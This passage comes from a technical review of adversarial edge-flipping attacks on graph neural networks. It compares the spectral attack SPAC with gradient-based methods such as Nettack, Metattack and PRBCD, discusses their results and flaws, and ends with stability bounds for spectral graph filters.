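The last step turns the fractions back into real flips by using each Δ_ij as the probability that SPAC flips that pair. In the small example, the first pair always flips, the second flips 65% of the time and the third 35%. A draw contains exactly two flips 54.5% of the time and exceeds the budget 22.75% of the time. Xu, Chen and colleagues therefore make several draws and keep the best-scoring one within the budget.

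The resulting set of flips is not guaranteed to be the best possible. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) notes that SPAC relies on iterative optimisation and offers no closed-form optimal attack. The paper derives a closed-form optimal attack for changes to node features, but not to edges.

### The faster approximation

SPAC needs a full eigen-decomposition at every step, which takes time proportional to n³ on a graph with n nodes. Lin and colleagues also propose a faster version, SPAC-approx. It restricts the distance to the 128 lowest and 64 highest eigenvalues, on the grounds that the ends of the spectrum carry the most information about the graph's structure. It also computes exact eigenvalues only every tenth step and uses a first-order estimate in between. They report that changing these settings did not dramatically reduce attack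 performance.

The table gives average running times in seconds for an evasion attack with a 5% budget. BlogCatalog is a social network of 5,196 bloggers with 171,743 edges.

| Graph | DICE | GF-Attack | SPAC | SPAC-approx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55.58 | 66.73 | 212.53 | 75.46 |
| CiteSeer | 46.72 | 57.22 | 116.07 | 60.93 |
| PolBlogs | 14.84 | 21.73 | 44.18 | 22.98 |
| BlogCatalog | 127.72 | 132.23 | 352.52 | 147.34 |

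The approximation is about two to three times as fast as SPAC and slightly slower than GF-Attack. In theory, the speedup over SPAC should be much larger. Lin and colleagues give the approximation's complexity as (1 + 192/10) n² per step, and on Cora n³ is 134 times that. If SPAC's running time grew as n³, it would also take 1.8 times as long on CiteSeer, which has more nodes than Cora, but it took about half as long. DICE, described below, picks edges at random subject to a check on their labels, but it took 56 seconds on Cora, compared with 0.05 seconds for purely random flips. The measured times may therefore include a good deal of work besides choosing edges.

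The first-order estimate has a flaw. The spectral distance uses the ordinary eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, and for those the first-order change is u^T ΔL_sym u, with u a unit-length eigenvector of L_sym. Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives a different formula:

Δλ ≈ u^T (ΔL_sym - λ ΔM) u

where M is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of L_sym. The formula belongs to the generalised problem L_sym u = λ M u. It resembles the estimate for A u = λ D u, in which D does hold the row sums of A, but replacing A with a Laplacian gives a second matrix of little use. In the six-node graph its entries are 0.092 for nodes 1, 2, 5 and 6 and -0.150 for nodes 3 and 4. If all nodes have the same degree, every entry is zero and the generalised problem breaks down. The theorem also gives the change opposite signs in two places, which is harmless because the distance squares it.

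The table shows the effect of adding edge 1-6 to the six-node graph, and how much the extra term matters. Both formulas use the ordinary unit-length eigenvectors. This check is not in the paper.

| Normalised eigenvalue | Before | Ordinary formula | Theorem 1 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.205 | 0.452 | 0.455 | 0.423 |
| Largest | 1.629 | 1.639 | 1.555 | 1.667 |

The two estimates are almost equal for the second eigenvalue, because the extra term is multiplied by λ, which is small there. The theorem predicts that the largest eigenvalue will fall by 0.073, but it rises by 0.038. SPAC-approx tracks 64 eigenvalues at the high end of the spectrum. The exact computation at every tenth step limits how long such an error can last, but the steps in between may push some eigenvalues in the wrong direction.

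Using the 128 lowest eigenvalues is also a problem on untrimmed graphs, where many eigenvalues are zero (78 on Cora and 438 on CiteSeer). A 5% budget allows 226 flips on CiteSeer. Even if every flip joined two components, more than 200 components would remain, so the 128 lowest eigenvalues would all still be zero. If Lin and colleagues attacked the whole graph, as their count of 3,312 nodes suggests, these eigenvalues could not contribute to the distance that real flips achieve. The relaxed search would not reveal this, because it can connect all the components at once by spreading small fractional edges over thousands of node pairs.

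### Damage without model gradients

Lin and colleagues tested both versions on a two-layer GCN trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, and measured its error on 1,000 randomly chosen test nodes. The main baselines were GF-Attack and DICE.

DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". It comes from *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (2016), where it helps a group of people evade community-detection software. The group cuts some links among its members and uses the rest of its budget to link members to outsiders. The heuristic is deliberately simple so that people can apply it without knowing the whole network. In attacks on classifiers, classes take the place of the group. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) describes the usual version, which at random either removes an edge within a class or adds one between classes.

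This version of DICE is a demanding comparison for SPAC because it needs the true class of every node, including the test nodes. The meta-learning paper notes that this gives it more information than all the attacks it is compared with there. *DeepRobust* (2020), which describes the software library that Lin and colleagues used, classifies it as a white-box attack. Lin and colleagues list it with the black-box attacks, though they acknowledge that it uses labels.

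The table gives the share of test nodes that the GCN misclassified at a 5% budget, with evasion first and poisoning second in each cell. Lin and colleagues label these figures as percentages, but they are fractions, so 0.184 means 18.4%.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.295 | 0.128 | 0.276 |
| Random | 0.189 / 0.189 | 0.301 / 0.309 | 0.153 / 0.126 | 0.280 / 0.277 |
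| DICE | 0.205 / 0.207 | 0.308 / 0.310 | 0.202 / 0.246 | 0.329 / 0.306 |
| GF-Attack | 0.198 / 0.195 | 0.311 / 0.306 | 0.179 / 0.202 | 0.333 / 0.334 |
| SPAC | 0.220 / 0.222 | 0.314 / 0.338 | 0.212 / 0.234 | 0.354 / 0.478 |
| SPAC-approx | 0.212 / 0.215 | 0.305 / 0.322 | 0.208 / 0.220 | 0.341 / 0.454 |

SPAC raises the error most in every comparison but one of the eight, poisoning on PolBlogs, where DICE raises it to 0.246 and SPAC to 0.234. PolBlogs has only two classes and no node features, so a GCN relies mostly on the edges, and DICE's knowledge of which edges cross between the classes may be especially valuable.

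Most of SPAC's margins over competing attacks are small. In the evasion test on Cora, SPAC raises the error from 0.184 to 0.220, against 0.205 for DICE and 0.198 for GF-Attack. With 1,000 test nodes, that is 36 extra mistakes for SPAC, 21 for DICE and 14 for GF-Attack. On CiteSeer, SPAC beats GF-Attack by three nodes under evasion. The published table has no error bars, so a lead of that size is weak evidence. SPAC's lead is much larger on BlogCatalog under poisoning, where it raises the error from 0.276 to 0.478, while the best competitor reaches 0.334.

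The poisoning results are also harder to explain than the evasion results. Lin and colleagues trained the GCN on the changed graph but tested it on the clean one. The graph filter is therefore intact at test time, so all the damage must come from the weights the GCN learned while the filter was disturbed. Spectral distance measures the disturbance but not how the weights respond to it.

SPAC-approx retains 53% to 95% of the extra error that SPAC causes. It retains the least on CiteSeer, with 53% under evasion and 63% under poisoning. Under evasion on CiteSeer, it does worse than DICE and GF-Attack and only slightly better than random flips. These weak results would fit an objective whose low end is stuck at zero, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

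GF-Attack beats random flips in seven of these eight comparisons, though it seldom did in the STACK paper's tests. Lin and colleagues did not test STACK or Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack, so the results don't show which spectral objective works best. They also found that adding spectral distance to attacks that follow the gradient of a classification loss usually made those attacks stronger.

### The appeal to generalisation bounds

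Lin and colleagues cite two theoretical results to explain why moving the eigenvalues should hurt a GCN, but neither gives the attack much support. Both results are about the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data.

*Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Verma and Zhang, 2019) derives an upper bound on the expected generalisation gap of a single-layer GCN trained for T steps on m nodes. The derivation starts from how much the GCN's weights could change if one training node were replaced. The bound grows with λ_max^(2T) and shrinks as m increases. Lin and colleagues take λ_max to be the largest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, which an attacker can raise, but in the theorem it is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the graph filter.

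The largest eigenvalue of the GCN's filter, D̃^(-1/2) Ã D̃^(-1/2), is always 1, whatever edges the graph has, and that of the earlier filter without added self-edges, I + D^(-1/2) A D^(-1/2), is always 2. An attacker therefore can't loosen the bound for either filter by flipping edges. Verma and Zhang use this property to argue that normalised filters are stable, unlike filters such as A + I, whose eigenvalues can grow with the size of the graph.

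Verma and Zhang's experiments support that contrast. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the unnormalised filter had a much larger generalisation gap than the normalised ones. But these experiments compared different filters on the same graph, not the same filter on clean and attacked graphs. The measured gap also levelled off during training, which the bound does not predict. Verma and Zhang take this as a sign that their bounds are pessimistic.

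The other result is that a generalisation estimate is inversely proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. Lin and colleagues attribute it to *Graph Laplacian Regularization for Large-Scale Semidefinite Programming*, by Weinberger, Zhu and colleagues. The citation is probably a mistake, because that paper uses Laplacian eigenvectors to work out the positions of sensors from the distances between them, and it contains no generalisation estimate. Verma and Zhang describe the same result in almost the same words and credit it to *Regularization and Semi-Supervised Learning on Large Graphs*, by Belkin, Matveeva and Niyogi (2004). The result is about Laplacian regularisation, an older method that penalises differences between the predictions for connected nodes, and not about GCNs.

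Even if the estimate applied to GCNs, it would often favour the wrong edges. Adding edge 1-6 to the six-node graph links the two clusters more closely, yet it lowers the estimated error because it raises the second eigenvalue of L. Removing edge 3-4 makes the estimated error infinite, but it leaves two cleanly separated triangles.

A bound of this kind only limits how large the error can be, so raising the bound does not necessarily increase the error. Both bounds also assume that the training and test data come from the same source, which is not true of an evasion attack, where the graph changes after training. The case for spectral distance therefore rests on the error rates and on its link to the change in the filter matrix.

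### What spectral distance misses

The table compares the five types of flip in the six-node graph by spectral distance, computed for the graph Laplacian, the normalised Laplacian that SPAC uses, and the GCN's filter. The last column shows how far each flip rotates the second eigenvector of L, which separates the two triangles.

| Flip | L | Normalised | GCN filter | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
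| Remove 1-2 | 2.00 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0° |
| Remove 3-4 | 1.62 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 14° |
| Remove 1-3 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 14° |
| Add 1-4 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 13° |
| Add 1-6 | 1.23 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 17° |

(After edge 3-4 is gone, the eigenvalue 0 occurs twice. The rotation refers to the eigenvector whose entries add up to zero.)

For L, removing edge 1-2 gives the largest distance but leaves the second eigenvector unchanged, while adding edge 1-6 gives the smallest distance and rotates that eigenvector the most. Every flip changes the eigenvalues of L by a total of 2, so the sum of the squared changes is largest when only one eigenvalue changes. Removing edge 1-2 reaches this maximum because it lowers one of the eigenvalues at 3 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The eigenvector of that eigenvalue is positive at node 1, negative at node 2 and zero everywhere else, so the flip affects only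 the contrast between two nodes in the same cluster.

After normalising, removing the bridge, 3-4, now scores highest, but the problem remains because removing 1-2 still scores higher than adding 1-6 (0.37 against 0.33). Like STACK's objective, the distance can't distinguish harmful changes from helpful ones, in this case because it treats a rise and a fall in an eigenvalue alike. *Spectral Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning on Graphs* (2022), a later paper on training graph models, separates the two directions by maximising the norm of the spectrum in one case and minimising it in the other.

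In all three distance columns, every removal also scores higher than every addition. This may hold only for such a small graph, since on Cora the version of SPAC that includes a classification loss added more edges than it removed.

Large changes to a graph can also leave its spectrum unchanged. Moving the bridge from 3-4 to 1-6 gives a distance of zero, as it did for STACK's L2, and graphs with quite different structures can share a spectrum too. Butler and Heysse (2015), in *A cospectral family of graphs for the normalized Laplacian found by toggling*, give the example of a star, in which one central node is joined to 2n - 1 others, and a graph with two groups of n nodes, in which every node is joined to every node in the other group. For n = 2, these are a star with three edges and a ring of four nodes, and both have the normalised spectrum 0, 1, 1, 2. For n = 5, the star has 9 edges and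 the other graph has 25.

An attacker can even remove a quarter of the edges of some graphs without changing any eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. In a special case of Butler and Heysse's main theorem, the graph is a ring of at least three nodes with a square built outwards on each of its edges. Deleting the outermost edge of every square leaves the normalised spectrum unchanged, although each outer node loses half of its edges. The eigenvalues of L do change, because they add up to twice the number of edges, whereas those of the normalised Laplacian add up to the number of nodes as long as none is isolated.

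Such exact coincidences are special cases, and an attacker who maximises the distance would pass over them. They matter because a graph filter's output depends on the eigenvectors as much as on the eigenvalues. A flip that rotates the eigenvectors but barely moves the eigenvalues can change the output substantially and still receive a low score. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they perturbed the eigenvalues "without controlling the eigenvectors", which also play an important role in spectral filters, and they suggest manipulating the eigenvectors to make the attack more effective.

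## Comparison with gradient-based structure attacks

Spectral attacks differ from other gradient-based structure attacks in their objective and in what the attacker must know to compute it. SPAC takes its optimiser from an attack on classification loss, but it maximises the change in the spectrum, which depends only on the edges. The better-known attacks maximise a task loss, usually a smooth substitute for a GCN's classification error. Computing that loss requires labels and a model, which can be the victim itself or a stand-in that the attacker trains.

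### Nettack

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, attack one chosen node at a time. Their method, Nettack, first trains a stand-in, or surrogate, on the clean graph. The surrogate is a two-layer SGC, the GCN without nonlinear steps, so its class scores are

F² X W

where F is the GCN's filter with self-edges, X holds the node features, and W is a single weight matrix, which stays fixed from then on. For a target node t, Nettack maximises

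(highest score of any wrong class) - (score of the true class)

A positive value means the surrogate misclassifies t. X W does not depend on the edges, so a flip affects the target only through row t of F². Nettack can therefore compute the new value exactly in constant time. It scores every permitted flip, makes the best one and repeats until the budget runs out. A statistical test rules out flips that would visibly change the graph's degree distribution. Nettack can also alter node features.

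Nettack does not use a gradient to score flips, although many papers describe it as gradient-based, including *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026). Zügner and colleagues avoided gradients because gradients, like first-order eigenvalue estimates, can be far off when a whole edge is added or removed.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2019), a later summary by the same group, reports results for a budget of the target's degree plus two. On Cora ML, Nettack reduced the share of targets that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%, while a comparison attack that followed the gradient left 3% correct. The gap was much wider on PolBlogs, with 6% correct under Nettack and 41% under the gradient attack. When Nettack could change only nodes other than the target, 64% of the Cora ML targets stayed correct.

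### Metattack

Nettack trains its surrogate once, so it ignores how the victim's weights will change when the victim trains on the poisoned graph. Zügner and Günnemann's Metattack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, takes this into account. It is a general attack and works in four steps:

1. Train the linear surrogate on the current graph from random weights, with 100 steps of gradient descent.
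2. Compute the attacker's loss with the final weights.
3. Differentiate this loss with respect to every entry of A, including A's influence on the weights.
4. Reverse the sign for existing edges, flip the pair with the highest score and return to step 1.

Step 3 is the expensive one. If θ_t stands for the weights after t steps and α for the learning rate, then θ_(t+1) = θ_t - α ∇_θ Loss(θ_t, A), and so

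dθ_(t+1)/dA = dθ_t/dA - α d/dA [∇_θ Loss(θ_t, A)]

The derivative therefore runs back through all 100 training steps. The result is called a meta-gradient.

The attacker does not have the test labels, so Metattack has two versions. Meta-Train raises the loss on the labelled training nodes. Meta-Self predicts the labels of the other nodes and then raises the loss measured against those predicted labels.

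With 5% of the edges changed, Meta-Self raised a GCN's error on Cora ML from 16.6% to 24.5%, and Meta-Train raised it to 22.0%. A version that treated the final weights as fixed raised it to only 17.2%, while the random heuristic DICE raised it to 18.0%, so most of the increase in error under the full attack comes from differentiating through training.

Zügner and Günnemann also tested weights trained on a clean Cora ML graph on a poisoned copy with 25% of its edges changed, and vice versa. Weights trained on the clean graph were 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph were only 52% accurate on the clean one. Metattack lowers accuracy almost entirely through its effect on the trained weights, so it would be a weak evasion attack.

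### Projected gradients and random blocks

Xu, Chen and colleagues developed the relaxation, projection and sampling steps later used in SPAC. Their own attack uses these steps to raise the victim's task loss, either cross-entropy (CE) or the Carlini-Wagner loss (C&W), which is based on the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. The victim's weights stay fixed for evasion, while a min-max version for poisoning alternates between training the weights on the changed graph and taking a gradient step on the edges. Unlike Metattack, the min-max version does not differentiate through training.

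On Cora, with a 5% budget, the cross-entropy attack raised a fixed GCN's error from 18.2% to 28.0%, while Meta-Self raised it to 22.7%. When the model was retrained, the error reached 29.6% under Meta-Self and 30.8% under the min-max attack. Meta-Self's large improvement with retraining fits the weight-swapping experiment.

All these attacks calculate a gradient for every pair of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) that such an attack needs around 20 GB of memory on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. For Products, a shopping network with 2.4 million nodes, the dense adjacency matrix alone would take 24 TB.

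PRBCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) optimises over only a random block of node pairs at a time. It takes a gradient step on the block, projects the values back to the budget, and replaces the pairs whose values have dropped to zero with new random pairs. If more than half the values are still above zero, it replaces the lowest half of the block instead. After a set number of rounds, it stops drawing new pairs, fine-tunes the ones it has, and samples the final flips. Memory use grows with block size instead of the square of the number of nodes.

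PRBCD can still be effective on a large graph, even though many node pairs never enter a block. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, a GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 66.2% under the dense attack and to 64.5% under PRBCD. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores the edges.

Task losses, like spectral distance, are imperfect proxies for the number of misclassified nodes. Geisler and colleagues also found that on large graphs, cross-entropy, the usual loss, often rose while accuracy stayed the same. Cross-entropy keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so an attack that maximises it may use much of its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. The Carlini-Wagner loss does not prioritise nodes near the decision boundary, so an attack can waste flips on nodes that are too secure to change. The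 group replaced both losses with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin, which levels off for nodes far from the boundary on either side.

### The two objectives on one graph

The six-node graph shows how much the objectives can differ. Suppose each triangle is one class, and X W in the linear surrogate is 1 for every node in the first triangle and -1 for every node in the second. A node's margin is its value after the filter F², with the sign reversed for the second triangle, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The table compares the average margin after each flip with the spectral distance that SPAC maximises.

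| Flip | Average margin, exact | Average margin, from the gradient | Spectral distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | | 0 |
| Add 1-6 | 0.470 | 0.317 | 0.33 |
| Add 1-4 | 0.542 | 0.440 | 0.22 |
| Remove 1-2 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.37 |
| Remove 1-3 | 0.706 | 0.704 | 0.40 |
| Remove 3-4 | 1.000 | 0.890 | 0.41 |

An attacker who follows the gradient of the task loss adds edge 1-6. The gradient overstates the harm from this flip by about 60% but still ranks all five flips correctly. SPAC instead removes edge 3-4, which helps the classifier by raising every node's margin to 1. In this example, the gradient is therefore a better guide for the attacker than the spectral distance, even though SPAC computes that distance exactly.

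The task loss is computed from the labels, so it can distinguish changes that harm the classifier from changes that help it. If connected nodes tended to belong to different classes, the same edge between the triangles could help the classifier, and a task-loss attack would select a different change. The spectral distance, which doesn't depend on labels, would be the same.

### Knowledge, cost and scale

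| Attack | What it raises | What it needs besides the edges | Largest graph attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | one node's loss on a surrogate | features, labels | about 20,000 nodes |
| Metattack | a surrogate's loss after training | features, training labels | about 20,000 nodes |
| Projected gradient | the victim's loss | features, true or predicted labels, the victim's weights | about 20,000 nodes |
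| PRBCD | the victim's loss | features, labels, the victim's weights | 2.4 million nodes; 111 million for single targets |
| GF-Attack | a bound on what a low-rank filter loses | features, in principle | about 20,000 nodes |
| SPAC | spectral distance | nothing | 5,196 nodes |

Lin and colleagues class Metattack as a white-box attack, but it never uses the victim's parameters. It needs the same information as a restricted black-box attacker plus the training labels, a setting Ngo and colleagues call "gray-box". An attacker without the victim's weights can also run the projected-gradient attack or PRBCD on a surrogate and hope that the flips transfer to the victim. The clearest difference between the spectral attacks and these gradient-based ones is therefore that the spectral attacks need no labels.

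Spectral attacks are no more computationally efficient than gradient-based attacks. SPAC uses the same dense matrix of candidate flips as the projected-gradient attack and adds an eigen-decomposition at every step. Its faster version takes less time but still stores a value for every pair of nodes. PRBCD's random blocks could in principle avoid this storage, because the spectral gradient for a pair needs only the eigenvector entries at its two nodes. Most of the computation would then go into finding the eigenvectors.

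In targeted attacks, the task-loss methods seem stronger. When Ngo and colleagues allowed one flip per target on Cora, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the targets it had previously classified correctly. GF-Attack lowered accuracy by 7.06 percentage points by changing one edge. The two experiments selected their targets differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The SPAC paper doesn't include a targeted version of the attack.

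### Transfer to other models

In theory, an attack that doesn't use a model should work equally well against many victim models, but Lin and colleagues tested SPAC only on a GCN and left other models to future work. Nettack and Metattack, by contrast, both transferred well to models other than their surrogates. Under Nettack, the share of Cora ML targets that DeepWalk classified correctly fell from 84% to 2%, although DeepWalk uses neither node features nor graph convolution.

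Metattack can be compared only roughly with Bojchevski and Günnemann's spectral attack, which they designed for DeepWalk, because the measures and the permitted flips differ. On Cora ML, Metattack changed 5% of the edges and raised DeepWalk's error by 7.8 points, while the spectral attack removed 6.3% of the edges and lowered DeepWalk's F1 score by 4.7 points. On CiteSeer, Metattack did not raise DeepWalk's error (34.8% before, 34.6% after), while removing 6.8% of the edges by the spectral score lowered F1 by 5.7 points. Neither family is clearly better at transfer in these results.

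Attacks optimised on one model may transfer less well to others. When Ngo and colleagues ran PRBCD on a GCN surrogate, it was competitive against GCN victims. But in evasion tests on three other architectures, it no longer beat FGA, a simpler attack that greedily flips the edges with the largest gradient.

### Head-to-head results

Lin and colleagues ran five task-loss attacks alone and then added SPAC's objective to each one. The combined attack maximises

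task loss + β × spectral distance

with the same optimiser as the original attack. The table shows the share of test nodes misclassified at a 5% budget. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the task loss alone and the second for the combination.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | BlogCatalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evasion* | | | | |
| SPAC alone | 0.220 | 0.314 | 0.212 | 0.354 |
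| PGD-CE | 0.237 / 0.255 | 0.349 / 0.352 | 0.167 / 0.188 | 0.441 / 0.458 |
| PGD-C&W | 0.249 / 0.260 | 0.388 / 0.395 | 0.216 / 0.229 | 0.447 / 0.464 |
| *Poisoning* | | | | |
| SPAC alone | 0.222 | 0.338 | 0.234 | 0.478 |
| Min-max | 0.240 / 0.255 | 0.359 / 0.375 | 0.167 / 0.188 | 0.489 / 0.504 |
| Meta-Train | 0.290 / 0.285 | 0.392 / 0.412 | 0.274 / 0.298 | 0.360 / 0.377 |
| Meta-Self | 0.427 / 0.489 | 0.499 / 0.508 | 0.478 / 0.472 | 0.590 / 0.599 |

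PGD-CE and PGD-C&W are the projected-gradient attack with its two losses.

Used alone, SPAC does worse than the task-loss attacks in 17 of 20 comparisons. In evasion on Cora, it comes fairly close to PGD-CE, with an error rate of 0.220 against 0.237. In poisoning on the same graph, Meta-Self causes nearly twice the error rate that SPAC does (0.427 against 0.222). Access to labels and a surrogate evidently helps a poisoning attacker a great deal.

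SPAC's three wins are against PGD-CE and the min-max attack on PolBlogs and against Meta-Train on BlogCatalog. The PolBlogs wins may reflect the weakness of cross-entropy that Geisler and colleagues described, because PGD-C&W, which uses the same optimiser with a different loss, narrowly beats SPAC there. The min-max attack and PGD-CE also have identical figures on PolBlogs, 0.167 and 0.188. The attacks and their settings differ, so the match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

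Adding spectral distance to the task loss increases the damage in 18 of the 20 cases. The exceptions are Meta-Train on Cora, where the error falls from 0.290 to 0.285, and Meta-Self on PolBlogs, where it falls from 0.478 to 0.472. The error rises most for Meta-Self on Cora, from 0.427 to 0.489. A typical increase is about 1.5 percentage points, or 15 of the 1,000 test nodes. The consistent direction, more than any single gap, suggests that spectral distance is a useful addition to a task loss, even though it works poorly by itself.

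A stronger baseline might erase some of these gains. Xu, Chen and colleagues report an error of 28.0% for their cross-entropy attack on Cora with the same budget, which is higher than both PGD-CE and the combination in the table. The two papers start from nearly the same clean error, 18.2% and 18.4%. Xu, Chen and colleagues report settings of 200 steps and an initial step size of 200, while Lin and colleagues used 100 steps and an initial step size of 5. The step sizes may not be on the same scale, but Lin and colleagues' baseline may have been poorly tuned. If so, the spectral term could be improving the search rather than adding information that the task loss lacks. On CiteSeer, the cross-entropy results differ by only about one point, and Lin and colleagues report the stronger C&W baseline.

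### Which edges the attacks choose

Lin and colleagues compared the flips of PGD-CE with those of the combined attack, SPAC-CE, on Cora at a 40% budget, eight times the budget in the table above. SPAC-CE added more edges between classes than PGD-CE and removed fewer of them. On a small random graph with visible clusters, SPAC without any task loss also added edges between clusters at a 5% budget and removed edges within them, much as DICE does with classes.

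They explain the Cora result by arguing that SPAC-CE strengthens the links between clusters, which confuses the classifier. But they also report that its graph has smaller low eigenvalues than PGD-CE's. New links between clusters normally raise the low eigenvalues, as adding edge 1-6 does in the six-node graph, so the spectral and spatial findings seem to conflict, possibly because the classes in Cora do not match the clusters given by the low eigenvectors.

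Metattack also mostly adds edges between classes. On Cora ML, 71.4% of its flips added an edge between two classes and 15.3% removed an edge within a class. DICE makes only these two kinds of flip and does far less damage, so it must matter which pairs of nodes are chosen. Zügner and Günnemann looked for a pattern in the centrality, degree and distance of the chosen nodes but found only a slight tendency towards low-degree nodes and distant pairs.

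The position of the training nodes is a much better clue to how Metattack works. On Cora with 10% of the nodes labelled, more than 95% of Metattack's flips touch at least one training node, compared with about 19% of random node pairs. Allowing only flips that touch training nodes leaves the attack about as strong, while banning those flips makes it much weaker. After an attack with a 25% budget, an average of 42% of a training node's neighbours share its class, compared with 70% for the other nodes. The model therefore learns from neighbourhoods unlike those of the nodes it has to classify.

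The projected-gradient attack also concentrates its flips around the training nodes, though less than Metattack does. A defender can easily counter this by training on the validation nodes instead, which recovers much of the accuracy lost to Metattack because the attacker prepared the graph for a different training set. Spectral distance does not depend on which nodes have labels, so SPAC cannot target them, and a defender has no particular reason to expect the same countermeasure to work against it.

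### Limits of the comparison

Lin and colleagues tested only one type of victim model, on small graphs. They set β in proportion to each graph's density, at 1.4 for Cora, 0.8 for CiteSeer, 13 for BlogCatalog and 15 for PolBlogs. They found this rule by experiment, so it may not hold for graphs unlike these four, although SPAC-CE's results changed little when they varied β.

Their poisoning test is more of a problem because it scores the victim on the clean graph. This favors Metattack, which works through the weights, and misses any harm SPAC does by distorting the filter at prediction time. In practice, a model trained on a poisoned graph would usually also make its predictions on that graph.

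The experimental set-up can affect the reported error more than the choice of attack. For Meta-Self at a 5% budget, the reported GCN error is 24.5% on Cora ML in the original paper, 29.6% on Cora in Xu, Chen and colleagues' retraining test, and 42.7% on Cora in Lin and colleagues' test. The three experiments differ in the version of the graph, the number of labels and the graph used for testing.

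Ngo and colleagues reran several attacks under common rules, in more than 453,000 experiments. They considered only targeted attacks and chose them partly by citation count. The benchmark includes Nettack, the projected-gradient attack, PRBCD, FGA, SGA (which searches a small subgraph around the target) and the newer GOttack (which selects nodes by their structural role). It includes no spectral attack. Metattack is outside the benchmark's scope but is also still used. *Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses it to test a new robust model, and *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) extends the meta-gradient idea to link prediction.

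PRBCD is now commonly used on large graphs. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) ran it against a defended model on a citation graph with 169,000 nodes, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapted it for poisoning. Spectral attacks appear less often. *Spectral Augmentation for Self-Supervised Learning on Graphs* tested its models against GF-Attack and Metattack at budgets of 5% and 20%, but *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* still described spectral attacks as the less common kind in October 2026.

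The benchmark results suggest that SPAC still needs to be tested against a simple baseline and on graphs where connected nodes often differ in class. Ngo and colleagues included a baseline that takes little compute, picking edges from node degrees and features without gradients or a surrogate. Against defended models on three citation networks, it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings. The type of graph also matters a great deal. Nettack was the strongest attack overall on the citation networks, where connected nodes tend to share a class. On Squirrel, where they often do not, a single flip by Nettack fooled a GCN on 1.9% of targets, compared with 69.9% for PRBCD. A label-free attack such as SPAC cannot adapt to that difference, and the results on the four graphs in the SPAC paper do not show how much this weakens the attack.

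Node degree also strongly affected misclassification. Across all seven attacks, the rates for high-degree nodes on the citation networks were only 5% to 28%, even without a defence. Attacks on the normalised Laplacian may have the same weakness because, to first order, the maximum change an edge flip can make to an eigenvalue shrinks as the degrees of its two nodes grow. Lin and colleagues report only overall error rates, which would hide such a pattern.

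## Which parts of the spectrum resist attack, and the defences built on them

High degrees limit how far edge flips can change the output of a whole graph filter, as well as how far they can move a single eigenvalue. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, bounded the change in output in terms of the degrees around the flipped edges and how many flips share a node.

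### A bound from degrees and concentration

Write E for the change in the normalised Laplacian and ‖E‖ for its largest absolute eigenvalue. Kenlay and colleagues call a filter g linearly stable if

‖g(L_sym') - g(L_sym)‖ ≤ C ‖E‖

for some constant C. The left-hand side is the largest change that the flips can cause in the filter's output for an input of length 1. For the smoothing filter 1/(1 + cλ), C = c. A polynomial filter with coefficients θ_k has C equal to the sum of k|θ_k|, provided that the eigenvalues of its matrix lie between -1 and 1. A K-layer SGC therefore has C = K.

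It remains to bound ‖E‖, which cannot exceed the largest sum of absolute values in any row of E. Each row belongs to one node. For a node of degree d, let r be the number of edges removed there, a the number added, and δ the smallest degree among its neighbours. Let d' and δ' be the values of d and δ after the attack, and let α be the largest relative change in degree among the node and its neighbours. Then ‖E‖ is at most the largest value, over all nodes, of

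r/√(dδ) + a/√(d'δ') + [α/(1 - α)] (d - r)/√(dδ)

The theorem assumes that no node is isolated before or after the attack and that α is below 1 everywhere, which means that no node's degree may double. The second condition is restrictive on sparse graphs, because adding one edge to a node of degree 1 breaks it.

If every flip belongs to a rewiring that leaves all degrees unchanged, the third term is zero and the bound becomes 2k/√(dδ), where k is the number of rewirings at the node. If all degrees are 100, the bound is 0.02 for one rewiring per node and 0.2 for ten rewirings at the same node.

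The six-node graph shows how loose the bound can be:

| Change | Actual ‖E‖ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 3-4 | 0.378 | 0.816 |
| Add 1-6 | 0.371 | 1.408 |
| Remove 1-2 | 0.596 | 1.225 |
| Replace 1-2 and 5-6 with 1-5 and 2-6 | 1 | 1 |

It is exact for the rewiring in the last row, but for adding 1-6 it is almost four times too high.

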